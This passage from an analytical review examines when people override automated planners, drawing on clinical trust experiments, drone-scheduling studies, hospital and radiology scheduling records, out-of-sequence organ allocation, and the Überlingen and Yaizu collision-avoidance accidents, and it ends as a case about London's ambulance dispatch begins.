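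This finding is weaker than it looks. Gombolay and colleagues report the difference between nine acceptances and four as significant (p = 0.036), but that value fits only a one-sided test, which ignores changes in the opposite direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.07. The 24 participants also include the 17 from an earlier conference paper, *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* (2016), so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

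Bad advice also had a lingering effect. When the computer's advice turned from bad to good, clinicians rejected 18% of it, compared with 12% among those in their second good session. A planner that recovers from a fault should therefore announce that it has recovered, and one that loses its data should stop recommending an order until the data is back. Staff should not be left to notice these changes themselves, because that is when their trust in the planner is least accurate.

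The robot's advice showed smaller changes, which Gombolay and colleagues regard as a possible benefit of giving the adviser a body. The evidence for that is thin, and hospitals are more likely to put a planner on a screen. The adviser also couldn't give reasons for its advice. A current language model could give a plausible reason for a bad recommendation, which might make the recommendation harder to reject, or it could state a false assumption that the clinician would recognise at once. An experiment with accept and reject buttons can't show which would happen more often.

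### Letting people change the weights

A supervisor could correct a planner more precisely by changing its priorities than by accepting or rejecting its schedules. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) tested how well people do this under time pressure. Thirty students and researchers each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and, when orders allowed, destroyed hostile ones. The planner proposed schedules, and a button flashed whenever a new one was at least 5% better than the current schedule.

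Clare and colleagues tested three groups. One group of ten used a planner with fixed weights. The second could choose one of five priorities at a time, such as covering more ground, tracking targets or saving fuel. The third could switch on any combination of the five. The researchers allowed only "on" and "off" because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

Each person completed two 20-minute missions, and in one of them new orders arrived every five minutes. The three groups did about equally well overall at searching for, tracking and destroying targets. Ten people per group may have been too few to detect a moderate difference, but the results do not support the idea that letting people set weights produces better schedules.

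People who could combine priorities answered questions about the mission more accurately than those with fixed weights, and in the changing mission they answered some messages faster. They also rated their own confidence and performance highest, but those ratings didn't correspond to better results, so a hospital shouldn't judge a planner by its users' confidence.

People who had to choose a single priority changed the weights about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 times for those who could combine priorities. They found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders were only to search. But three of the ten destroyed a hostile target while the orders forbade it, which nobody in the other two groups did. Clare and colleagues think the frequent changes made errors more likely.

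A human had to approve every weapon launch, and these three people approved launches that their orders prohibited. Requiring approval adds little protection when the person who made the mistake also confirms it. A ban like this should be a hard constraint in the planner, like a start deadline.

For an operating theatre, the experiment suggests giving the coordinator a few settings that can be combined, such as "reduce waiting" and "avoid overrun". A menu that allowed only one at a time would force the coordinator to keep switching between them. Even in the best version, the planner wasn't easy to understand. One participant who could combine priorities complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

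In an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues review, six people planned missions for several aircraft. Judged by mission time and the value of the targets, the best plans came from an interface that didn't let them change the weights. But participants said afterwards that they had also considered risk, and they preferred the interface that gave them the most control. Such systems are hard to score fairly because, as with the German helicopter pilots, people can score worse when they are weighing something the official score leaves out.

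Other work is more favourable to human intervention. Scott and colleagues, also cited in Clare's review, found that people improved vehicle routes planned by a program, though some people worked with the program much better than others.

### How often the planner should ask

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates of replanning in a similar vehicle simulation. They found that rapid replanning could raise the operators' workload and reduce the whole system's performance.

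Operators who ignored the planner's prompts and replanned rapidly also did worse. This could mean that they should have followed the prompts, but it could also be that struggling operators replan more often. For a coordinator, the safer conclusion is that both the operator and the planner can cause too much replanning, so a threshold that applies only to the planner's suggestions leaves the operator's replanning unchecked.

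Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that most operators changed the rate of replan alerts when they could. More replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking, so the best rate depended on which mattered more. In an operating theatre, frequent prompts might similarly reduce waiting but distract the coordinator from a patient who is getting worse on the ward.

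The evidence on how people choose a rate is mixed. Maere and Clare report that operators favoured particular intervals whatever rate they started at. But in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) report that the initial rate significantly influenced the rates operators chose later. Both could be true if people move towards a preferred rate but stop short of it. A hospital should therefore choose the default rate carefully, because coordinators who are free to change it may still stay close to it.

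People's expectations of the planner also affect their performance. In the 2010 experiment on replanning rates, people with video game experience worked more closely with the planner and performed better. But Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, found that frequent players were more likely to trust the automation too much. Clare primed some of them to start with less trust and others with more, and those primed for less trust performed 10% better. A computer model of how trust, workload and performance affect one another had predicted the improvement.

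The comparison is between low and high trust, so it doesn't show whether lowering trust helped or raising it did harm. It also covers only frequent players, who may differ from hospital staff in more than their attitude to computers. Still, the experiment is one of the few attempts to change people's reliance on a planner before they start work, and it would be easy to try in a hospital. New coordinators could learn on their first day what information the planner lacks, such as where the surgeon's assistant is or when someone last took C's blood pressure.

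## What records of overrides in daily use show

Unlike in an experiment, where researchers choose which recommendations are wrong, nobody in a working hospital has a list of the wrong ones. Anyone who studies real overrides has to work out from the records how often people departed from the computed order, why they did so and whether it helped. Many records show only how often it happened, and some show none of the three.

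### Two hours a day in Ningxia

*Development and clinical application of an Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that a large teaching hospital in Ningxia, in north-western China, introduced in July 2025. The hospital uses about 52 theatres and performs nearly 220 operations a day. One button assigns theatres by fixed rules, looking first for the theatre reserved for that surgeon on that weekday, then for the surgical team's theatre, then for the department's. A second button assigns nurses from the matching specialty. Staff can change any assignment.

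Scheduling took 7 hours a day before the program and 2 hours with it. Of those 2 hours, staff spend about 30 minutes checking the program's assignments, 60 minutes adjusting them by hand for complex or special cases, and 30 minutes inserting emergencies, which the program can't do. Staff therefore spend three quarters of the remaining time changing the program's schedule.

Liang and colleagues don't count the changes or break them down by reason. An hour a day is enough to change about 30 operations at two minutes each, but only six at ten minutes each.

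The share of operations with a nurse from the matching specialty, one of the main measures, rose from 78.6% to 94.3%. The program assigns nurses by specialty, so the rise mostly shows that it follows its own rule. This measure would also make some good overrides look like mistakes. If a scheduler gives a frail patient the most experienced nurse on duty, and that nurse belongs to another specialty, the operation counts as a mismatch. The mismatch may also lower the nurse's performance score, 30% of which is based on matching.

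The saving in time is probably real, though its size is less certain. The study compares the first half of 2025 with the second and has no control hospital, so practice or other changes at the hospital may have contributed. The methods section says an independent research assistant recorded the times using the system's logs, but the list of limitations says the schedulers recorded their own. The test statistic for the saving is also wrong. It is given as 8.32 but should be about 52 based on the published averages. The difference is significant either way, but these errors make the other figures harder to trust.

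Liang and colleagues didn't measure patients' waiting times, cancellations or complications, so their results don't show whether the hour of manual changes was the most valuable part of the scheduler's day or just habit.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Even a complete count of overrides wouldn't answer that question. Suppose the coordinator says "C first" only on days when C really has got worse, so that C's weight is 10 instead of 4. Staff follow the planned order A, B, C on ordinary days, at a cost of 450, and the order C, A, B on override days, at a cost of 690. An analyst comparing the two would report that overrides raise the cost by 53%. But the plan would have cost 990 on the override days, so each override saved 300. The comparison suffers from selection bias because the cases in which people override differ from the others before anyone intervenes.

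The records show 690 both for the override that saves 300 and for the mistaken one that wastes 240. To tell them apart, someone has to record how ill C turned out to be and what the planner would have done.

The bias can also favour overrides. If a coordinator rearranges the list mainly on quiet days, those days will go well even if the changes make no difference.

For the same reason, an override rate is hard to interpret on its own. Participants in the São Paulo hospital's daily meeting departed from the suggested priority in about one case in five. That could mean the suggestions were poor, the participants were stubborn, or one patient in five was unusual in some way.

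### Radiologists who chose their own next case

The best way to avoid selection bias is to let chance influence who departs from the order. Ibanez, Clark and colleagues studied a setting where this happened in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, using records of 2.4 million scans read by doctors at a radiology services company. Company policy was to read scans in order of arrival, but doctors could pick another scan from their queue. According to a summary reposted by Local Job Network, the average queue held 5.6 scans, and doctors read about 42% of scans out of order.

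Doctors tended to choose scans they expected to finish quickly, or scans similar to the one they had just read. More experienced doctors departed from the order more often.

The company assigned scans to queues at random, so chance determined whether a doctor had a tempting scan waiting behind the first one. Doctors who did were more likely to read scans out of order. The researchers could use this chance variation to estimate how reading out of order affects reading time. The method assumes that a tempting scan affects reading time only by making the doctor more likely to read out of order.

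Leaving the order made doctors slower. Health Imaging gives the overall increase in reading time as 13%, or 2,494 hours a year for the company. The online appendix makes it possible to separate the kinds of choice. In one version of the model, for a doctor with no previous cases:

- Jumping to the scan with the shortest expected time made reading it about 14% slower than reading an ordinary scan in order.
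- Jumping to a scan similar to the last one made it about 5% slower.
- When a similar scan happened to come next anyway, the doctor read it about 1% faster.

Grouping similar work helps a little, but looking for similar work takes more time than the grouping saves. Experience reduces the loss only slowly. In the same version of the model, the basic penalty for leaving the order falls from 8.3% to 8.0% after 10,000 more scans.

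This is some of the strongest evidence against letting people reorder their own work, but it covers only speed. A doctor who spent 20 seconds finding the scan of a patient with a suspected stroke would count as slow. The doctors were also departing from order of arrival, which is easier to improve on than an optimised schedule. And the same doctor searched the queue and read the scan, whereas a coordinator can think about the next patient while the surgeon is still operating.

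Incentives can distort such choices further. Imaging Technology News reports on a radiology platform where "expedited" scans included those of patients waiting to go home and free a bed. These scans had the highest share of delays. The researcher, Quiroga, thinks the likely cause is that the credits doctors earn for each scan don't reflect the work involved. Since correcting the credits would be very costly, Quiroga suggests limiting which scans doctors can choose from.

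Software can also put urgent scans at the top of the list. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises Momin and colleagues' review of 38 studies, in which programs that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for programs that only displayed a notification. The programs and hospitals differed between studies, so the reordering may not account for the whole gap. The review also leaves open what to do when a program mistakenly moves a seriously ill patient down the list, where a doctor working strictly from the top would reach them late.

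### Boxes that were too small

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, separate two reasons for overriding a program. In warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, workers get instructions from a program on which items to pack in which box and in what order. They departed from them for 5.8% of packages. Some of these were information deviations, in which the worker had information the program lacked and a better solution. Others were complexity deviations, in which the worker couldn't carry out the instructions exactly, or didn't want to.

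According to a slide presentation on the study by Imdahl, about three quarters of the changes were to a larger box, and packing took 50% longer in those cases. The 50% figure is a raw comparison, and awkward packages probably take longer to pack in any box.

Sun's team therefore ran a randomised trial. A new version of the program predicted which packages workers would probably move to a larger box, and adjusted its instructions for them in advance. Among those packages, the share that workers switched fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. If each switch really added 50% to packing time, the drop in switching would explain only about a 2.5% saving. The new instructions probably also helped workers who would have struggled with the smaller box.

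The trial shows that past overrides can improve a program enough to make some future ones unnecessary. For example, if a coordinator always rejects schedules that leave only five minutes to clean a theatre, the planner should allow more time for cleaning. But copying every frequent override would be a mistake. Some coordinators may regularly move a particular surgeon's patients forward because that surgeon complains the loudest. The trial doesn't show whether the worker or the program should prevail, because nobody in it lost the right to override.

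*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar distinction in records from a large retailer. Managers improved on a forecasting model when there was little past data or conditions were very uncertain, but they could make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from other people or had the wrong incentives. By analogy, a coordinator's estimate may be more reliable than the planner's for an operation the hospital has performed only twice, but less reliable just after an angry surgeon has called. The Ningxia hospital could test this if its schedulers gave a reason for each manual change.

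The Shopifreaks newsletter item *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* reports that Amazon managers bypassed a program that assigns warehouse staff. Some complained that it recommended cuts after a brief slowdown or took people away from urgent areas. In a planning document, Amazon called enforcing the program's decisions "our highest-leverage mechanism". If the managers were sometimes right, enforcement will stop helpful overrides as well as lazy ones. The complaints alone don't show how often the managers were right.

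### Edited operation times

Some overrides never appear in the records as overrides. With the original weights, the planner puts C first if C's operation is expected to take less than 60 minutes. A surgeon who changes the expected time from 120 minutes to 55 therefore gets C into theatre first without giving any instruction about the order. If the operation then takes 120 minutes, A and B start 65 minutes later than planned, and the log shows only that an operation overran.

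Surgeons edit the predicted lengths of their operations. Medical Xpress' *Intervention with surgeons improves the accuracy of predicted operating room time* (2024) describes work by Elsaqa and colleagues at three hospitals, where the records system predicts an operation's length from the surgeon's previous similar cases. The researchers suggest that surgeons may change a prediction because they don't trust it, because they think it takes too little account of how much cases vary, or because they want to fit an extra or urgent case into a full day.

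Elsaqa's team urged surgeons, in a virtual meeting and follow-up e-mails, not to change the predicted lengths of operations. An operation of at least 150 minutes counted as accurately scheduled if it finished within 30 minutes of the predicted length. For shorter operations, the margin was 20%. Accuracy improved, according to the article. By contrast, training the anaesthesiologists in ordered priorities didn't reduce waiting, perhaps because changing how one makes decisions is harder than leaving a prediction unchanged.

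Programs can also predict better than people on average. Duke Health's press release *Algorithm Improves Accuracy of Scheduling Surgeries* reports that machine-learning models were 13% more accurate than human schedulers and could save about $79,000 in overtime over four months. Duke had used its model for more than 33,000 cases. But an average doesn't show which edits to reject. A surgeon who knows that a patient has scar tissue from three earlier operations may be right to add an hour, even if most edits make the prediction worse.

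Edited times are much easier to judge than edited orders. Once patient C has gone first, nobody can find out how C would have fared in last place, but an operation's length probably depends very little on what somebody typed beforehand. If the hospital keeps both the program's prediction and the surgeon's edit, it can compare each with the operation's actual length. After a few hundred cases, it would know whose edits help, and for which operations. If the software overwrites the prediction, the hospital can't make this comparison.

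### Radiotherapy lists sorted again

Researchers can also run a program on old records and compare its list with the one staff produced. Gurjar, Lindberg and colleagues (2024) did this in *A data-driven approach to solve the RT scheduling problem* for 4,571 patients due to start radiotherapy at a Swedish hospital in 2022. Their program ranks patients by the aim of their treatment and by the gap between their first and last preferred start dates. Anyone still waiting from an earlier week moves up.

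| Delayed patients | Staff's list | Program's list |
|---|---|---|
| High priority | 338 | 213 |
| Low priority | 298 | 366 |
| Total | 636 | 579 |

The program's list has 57 fewer delayed patients, about 9% of the total. It has 125 fewer delays among high-priority patients and 68 more among low-priority ones. These priority labels are the program's own, and Gurjar and colleagues caution that they don't necessarily match clinical priority, so the trade may not be as good as it looks. Staff who put a patient ahead for a medical reason missing from the program's ranking would appear to have made a mistake.

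The two lists also don't seem to contain the same people. Each has 4,571 patients, but the staff's list has 245 with chest tumours and the program's has 346. Reordering the same patients could change when they start, but not how many have chest tumours. Some of the difference in delays may therefore come from comparing different groups.

No patient received treatment according to the program's list, so the list was never tested by a broken machine or a patient who arrived too ill to treat. Gurjar and colleagues expect staff to depart from the list in such situations, and warn that later lists may get worse if nobody runs the program regularly. They propose letting staff edit the list directly, so that the next run starts from what happened.

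### Organs offered out of order

The United States has a national record of clinical overrides in organ transplantation. When an organ becomes available, a computer ranks eligible patients by medical urgency, distance and other factors in a list called a "match run". The organisation that recovers the organ is supposed to offer it in that order. *Staying Compliant*, guidance from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the system, defines an allocation out of sequence as one that deviates from the match run and isn't consistent with national policy. Analysts identify these cases from codes that staff enter when they bypass a patient.

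Such cases used to be rare:

| Period | Organs | Out of sequence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | All | About 1% | Wilkerson |
| 2020 | Kidneys | 342 (2%) | Hooper Lundy |
| 2023 | Kidneys | 2,927 (16%) | Hooper Lundy |
| 2024 | Kidneys | 4,595 (22.6%) | HCPLive |
| 2024 | All | 18–19% | Wilkerson; Becker's Hospital Review |
| June 2025 | All | 15.2% | Becker's Hospital Review |

The figures for all organs come from an official letter, *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025), and from *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* (Becker's Hospital Review), which cites a federal dashboard for the June figure. The kidney figures come from two research studies. The law firm Hooper Lundy summarised one in *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025), and HCPLive reported the other (2026).

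The argument for bypassing patients is that a kidney deteriorates while staff work down the list. The Independent's *Less-than-perfect organs for transplant list recipients is Medicare’s latest proposal* reports that many hospitals refuse kidneys from older or sicker donors, even when the medical criteria suggest a good match. If the first 300 offers are going to fail, staff who follow the list may end up with a kidney that nobody can use. Going straight to a hospital that is likely to accept may save it. The skipped patients lose little, because their hospitals would have refused the kidney anyway.

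The record doesn't clearly show that out-of-sequence transplants save kidneys from being discarded. These transplants rose almost ninefold between 2020 and 2023, but the proportion of kidneys discarded also rose, by 6.8%. Selection bias matters most here because many organisations have been recovering more kidneys from older and sicker donors, which are harder to place. Discards might have risen even further without the out-of-sequence transplants, but the figures are also consistent with the practice saving no kidneys.

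Comparing the two kidneys of one donor removes much of this problem, since both come from the same body. The study that HCPLive reports looks at paired kidneys transplanted in and out of sequence. It identified 15,602 kidneys from 8,544 donors with out-of-sequence transplants. Where a hospital accepted one kidney of a pair through the normal list, it is harder to argue that the other was about to be wasted. (It isn't impossible, because one kidney may be damaged or may spend longer in transport.)

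The same study found that staff were leaving the list much earlier, with the median position falling from 393 to 28. A kidney that has been refused 392 times is plainly hard to place, but 27 refusals are much weaker evidence. Staff might reply that they have learned to recognise a difficult kidney sooner, and that leaving the list at position 393 is often too late. Testing that would require following similar kidneys that stayed on the list past position 28.

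The case against bypassing is that it harms patients who follow the rules and wait for years, and who can't object because they can't see that somebody skipped them. Research summarised by Hooper Lundy found significant socioeconomic disparities in who received kidneys out of sequence, and the preprint *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* concludes that the practice is making inequities worse. Becker's Hospital Review, citing *The New York Times*, attributes part of the increase to clinicians who put favouritism and ease ahead of fairness. The patient organisation DPC (2025), whose board consists of dialysis and transplant patients, asked HRSA to investigate whether the practice reduces the number of discarded organs and to publish the findings.

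Both sides could be right, since bypassing may save some kidneys and still give them to the wrong people. Staff could move fast without choosing the recipient themselves if a second list, computed in advance, ranked the patients whose hospitals had already agreed to take difficult kidneys. The equivalent in theatre is an agreed order of stand-by patients for when C isn't ready, so that the coordinator doesn't have to pick whoever is easiest to fetch.

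### The federal response

HRSA (2025) wrote to the national transplant network on 21 February 2025 about "potentially widespread non-compliance" and demanded a plan by the end of March. The network's reply, OPTN (2025), had to cover better definitions and compliance with the rule on wasted organs, which is usually cited to justify departing from the list. In July, HRSA told the network to be guided by transparency and by fairness, meaning that organs should go to patients in the order of the match run. HRSA says in *Allocation out of sequence (AOOS)* that it aims to limit bypasses to "rare, well-justified, and transparent exceptions". According to its *September 2025 Update* (2025), the agency had developed a dashboard to monitor individual organisations and the whole system.

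The rate was lower in June 2025 than in 2024, which may mean that the pressure worked or that people were recording overrides differently. In December 2025, HRSA raised concerns about a practice called an "open offer", in which a patient accepts an organ but the hospital decides to give it to a back-up patient instead. Staff at the procurement organisation then typically change the first patient's "yes" to "no", so the record shows that the patient declined and the organ went to the next person in the proper order.

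The preprint *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* reports that unusual codes hid some of the bypasses in match runs from 2021 to 2023, so counts that rely on the standard codes are probably too low. The network finalised its analytic definition of out-of-sequence allocation only in June 2025, and the first figures based on it were scheduled for the 2025 edition of the official OPTN/SRTR annual report on kidney transplants.

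Not all patients want stricter enforcement. In a February 2026 letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), patient groups objected to a federal decision on lungs because it appeared to override the unanimous recommendations of the network's own lung committee. They also argued that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had "largely resolved itself". A single national bypass rate can't settle that dispute because it combines lungs with kidneys, which made up a large share of the bypasses in 2024.

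The reform was still incomplete in late 2026. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, had found that the health department lacked detailed plans for the next phase of its wider overhaul of organ allocation. On 3 November 2026, the federal Medicare agency finalised new rules for the 55 procurement organisations. In *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the rules to open 35 service areas to competition. An organisation that could lose its territory over poor results may have even more reason to send a kidney wherever it is sure the kidney will be accepted.

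The agency had also proposed a definition of "medically complex organ", but dropped it because experts didn't agree on what counts as complex. Without a definition, it is harder to write a precise exception for kidneys at risk of being wasted. Until there is an agreed test, the staff who want to depart from the list will also judge whether a kidney is difficult enough to justify it.

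## Accidents in which human and automated instructions conflicted

Override records cover thousands of decisions but rarely show what would have happened if the other instruction had been followed. An accident investigation covers only one event, but investigators can sometimes reconstruct it second by second, including what each person knew. The most detailed reconstructions come from aviation, where 71 people died in one accident involving conflicting human and automated instructions. Aviation now has a rule that gives the automated instruction precedence over the human one.

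### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Their routes crossed near Überlingen, in airspace controlled from Zurich. The German federal investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs the last minutes of both flights from the aircraft's recorders.

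Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It first warns pilots of nearby traffic and then, if a collision becomes likely, orders them to climb or descend. (The official term for such an order is a "resolution advisory".)

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
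| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot starts to descend. At the same moment, TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb, and the captain answers, "He is guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio |
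| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

Both aircraft descended because the Boeing's crew followed their TCAS orders while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The Tupolev's TCAS computer stored both aircraft's altitudes in steps of 128 feet, and the stored altitudes never differed by more than one step between the first order and the collision.

The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and was busy with a third aircraft arriving late at another airport. Technicians had switched his radar to a reduced mode, and he didn't know this had removed the visual warning of conflicts. A control centre in Karlsruhe received its own warning more than two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich eleven times, but the main telephone system was off for maintenance and the back-up was faulty. Karlsruhe's controllers didn't warn the crews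 directly, because the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first. Giving one person the decision was of little use because nobody could reach him and no deputy was available.

The controller never learned of the TCAS order to the Boeing either. TCAS didn't send its orders to controllers, and when the Boeing's crew reported theirs, another aircraft was calling him on a different frequency. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend, believed he had solved the problem, and turned back to the late arrival.

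The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS orders could also have worked alone. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

(*Final Report*, a re-analysis from the University of Glasgow, identified minor ambiguities and inconsistencies in the English version of the German report.)

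### How the two systems agree on opposite manoeuvres

TCAS sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes and uses its antenna to find the direction. Every second, it recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. At the altitude of this accident, it warns the crew when less than 48 seconds remain and gives an order when less than 35 remain.

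If both aircraft have the system, the two computers exchange data and coordinate their orders, so that one crew must climb and the other descend. The standard rate is 1,500 feet a minute. Suppose that two aircraft start at the same height and have 30 seconds left once their pilots have reacted. Ignoring the few seconds it takes to reach the full rate, an aircraft that climbs or descends moves 750 feet:

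| First aircraft | Second aircraft | Vertical distance (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs as TCAS orders | Descends as TCAS orders | 1,500 |
| Stays level | Descends as TCAS orders | 750 |
| Descends as the controller orders | Stays level | 750 |
| Descends as the controller orders | Descends as TCAS orders | 0 |

A crew that does the opposite of its order therefore loses its own half of the manoeuvre and cancels the other crew's half. It may not realise this, because neither cockpit displays the other's order. The Tupolev's crew did not take into account that the Boeing had very likely received the opposite order.

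TCAS can change its instructions as the situation develops, but this does not reliably prevent a collision when a crew does not follow them. The version on both aircraft could reverse an instruction in some circumstances, but in this accident it only instructed the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster.

A rule that the controller always overrides TCAS could also have kept these two aircraft apart, if both crews had followed it. The Boeing would have stayed level because the controller had not told it to move. The argument for giving TCAS priority is that it instructs both crews at once and updates every second, while a controller has to speak to one aircraft at a time. The first instruction to the Tupolev took almost eight seconds to say. The controller then told the crew to look for traffic at two o'clock, to their right, when the Boeing was at ten o'clock, to their left.

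### A near-collision with the same cause

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people almost collided off the Japanese coast near Yaizu. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission published its report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

A trainee controller and his supervisor had forgotten about flight 958, a DC-10 cruising at 37,000 feet. Flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing across its path. The controllers' conflict warning should have appeared three minutes before the aircraft came too close, but it appeared two and a half minutes late because the software projected straight flight paths and the 747 was turning. The trainee meant to tell the DC-10 to descend, but he gave the 747's flight number by mistake, and the supervisor didn't notice. A later instruction to descend went to flight 957, which didn't exist.

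TCAS ordered the 747 to climb just as it was starting to descend. The captain kept descending, and the DC-10 also descended, following its own TCAS order. The pilots avoided each other by eye at the last moment. The aircraft passed about 130 feet apart, according to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) in the ACAS II Bulletin, published by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The violent manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747.

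The captain did not follow the automated instruction to climb, for reasons that many supervisors would recognise. He had already started one manoeuvre and found it hard to switch to another. He could see the DC-10 and doubted that his own aircraft could climb well at that altitude. He also assumed that the controller had taken all the traffic into account, but the controller had named the wrong aircraft. The investigators found that, at that height and speed, crews can't reliably judge another aircraft's vertical movement by eye until the aircraft is very close. They also calculated that the 747 would have reached 37,800 feet if the captain had followed the instruction, about 2,000 feet above the height at which the two aircraft passed.

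In Japan and at Überlingen, the crews followed a controller who had less information about the immediate danger than TCAS had. A coordinator who has just examined patient C is much better placed to judge than either controller was, but a coordinator relaying a phone call may not be.

### What the rules said

Before these accidents, pilots could find official support for following either TCAS or the controller. The operating procedures of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, described TCAS as an aid and left pilots "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict. A separate ICAO document, its technical guidance, warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS order. A 1998 leaflet from the European aviation authorities said that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller. But the Tupolev's flight manual ranked looking out of the window and following the controller's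 instructions above TCAS, which it called an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a back-up to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow its orders without delay.

The BFU listed these contradictions among the causes of the collision. In October 2002, it recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS commands, whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after the command. The timing matters because both crews had begun to obey the controller before they could respond to TCAS. A rule that covered only simultaneous instructions would have left them to argue about which came first.

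ICAO later amended its rules to require pilots to follow the TCAS order even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would clearly endanger the aircraft. They must also follow it when they believe they can see the other aircraft. In 2001, American and German guidance still allowed exceptions for crews who could see the other aircraft.

The remaining exception depends on what pilots know about their aircraft. Someone who wrongly believes that a 747 can't climb at 37,000 feet could invoke it in good faith. After the accident, Japan Airlines therefore explained to its pilots that they could convert speed and spare engine power into height. The Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission wanted concrete descriptions of any exceptions and training in how to recognise them.

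The rule also ends the machine's precedence once TCAS announces that the conflict is over, and the crew then returns to the controller's last instruction. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path while the crew is following TCAS, but this restriction starts only when the crew reports the TCAS order. The Boeing crew's report came 23 seconds after its first TCAS order, and the controller missed the report. Both investigations therefore recommended sending TCAS orders automatically to controllers' screens.

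### What two accidents can establish

These investigations establish that when the automated systems on two aircraft coordinate their orders and one crew follows a human's instruction instead, the aircraft can end up moving toward each other. The Japanese case shows that this can happen without an unusual aircraft or one particular country's training.

Two accidents don't show how often controllers and TCAS disagree, or how often crews follow the controller over TCAS. Investigators study the cases that went badly, so a crew that ignored TCAS and passed safely may never appear in an accident report.

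These accounts also don't show how well pilots follow the amended rule. The ACAS II Bulletin was still urging pilots to obey it 21 years after the near-collision, but gives no compliance rate. Swiss investigators attributed another serious incident partly to a crew that followed TCAS at first but then went back to the controller's instructions.

The missing rate matters less for the aviation rule than for "C first". Coordinated orders separate the aircraft by design, and the reason for not moving the opposite way applies in every such encounter. Whether "C first" should override a plan depends much more on how often the coordinator and the planner are right, which can't be determined from one terrible case in which either was wrong.

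### Would the same rule suit an operating list?

The conditions that favour putting TCAS first are mostly missing from a theatre:

| Condition | Collision avoidance | Operating list |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | About 35 seconds | Usually minutes, and often the whole of the previous operation |
| Danger | Two aircraft passing too close | Several patients who may get worse, plus shortages of staff, beds and equipment |
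| Data | Measured directly, with new calculations every second | Partly typed in by hand and sometimes hours old |
| Coordination | Two machines give opposite orders that rely on each other | Usually one planner, which can replan around an instruction |
| What the human sees | The controller couldn't see the order | The coordinator can see the schedule |
| Changing course | The aircraft can turn a descent into a climb | Staff can rarely undo an operation that has started |

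Time is the most obvious difference, since staff can often check on C while A's operation is under way. If a patient stops breathing on a ward, staff have only seconds to act, but they need an emergency procedure rather than a new schedule.

The difference in data matters even more. TCAS can predict a collision from an aircraft's height and speed, whatever the reason for its descent. A planner's record may lack the one reading that should change the order, so the reason for letting TCAS override human instructions doesn't apply to the planner.

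The lesson about coordination applies better to scheduling. When half the staff follow the coordinator and half follow the planner, they can do more harm than if everyone followed the wrong one. Suppose the coordinator says "C first", but the ward is still following the planner's screen and sends A. The theatre is ready for C, and fetching C takes another 20 minutes. At the original weights, the order C, A, B scores 690, and the idle time adds 180, for a total of 870. That is worse than any of the six possible orders carried out without delay, the worst of which scores 720.

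Hospitals should therefore decide which order is in force and show it to everyone who acts on it, whether the human or the planner takes precedence. The planner should accept "C first" as an instruction and immediately update the order shown on the ward. TCAS, by contrast, had no way to take the controller's words into account.

The aviation rule could fit some narrower hospital tasks more closely. If two delivery robots meet in a corridor and their software directs one to reverse and the other to wait, a passing nurse shouldn't send the waiting robot either way without stopping both. Unlike the choice between A, B and C, this decision concerns movement over a few seconds, with both positions known.

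### London's ambulances

The London Ambulance Service had much poorer data when, on 26 October 1992, it began using a new computer system across the city to decide which ambulance should go to each call. The official inquiry, which reported in February 1993, found that the system needed almost perfect information about where each vehicle was and whether it was free. It didn't get that information, partly because radio coverage had gaps and partly because crews didn't always press the right status buttons.

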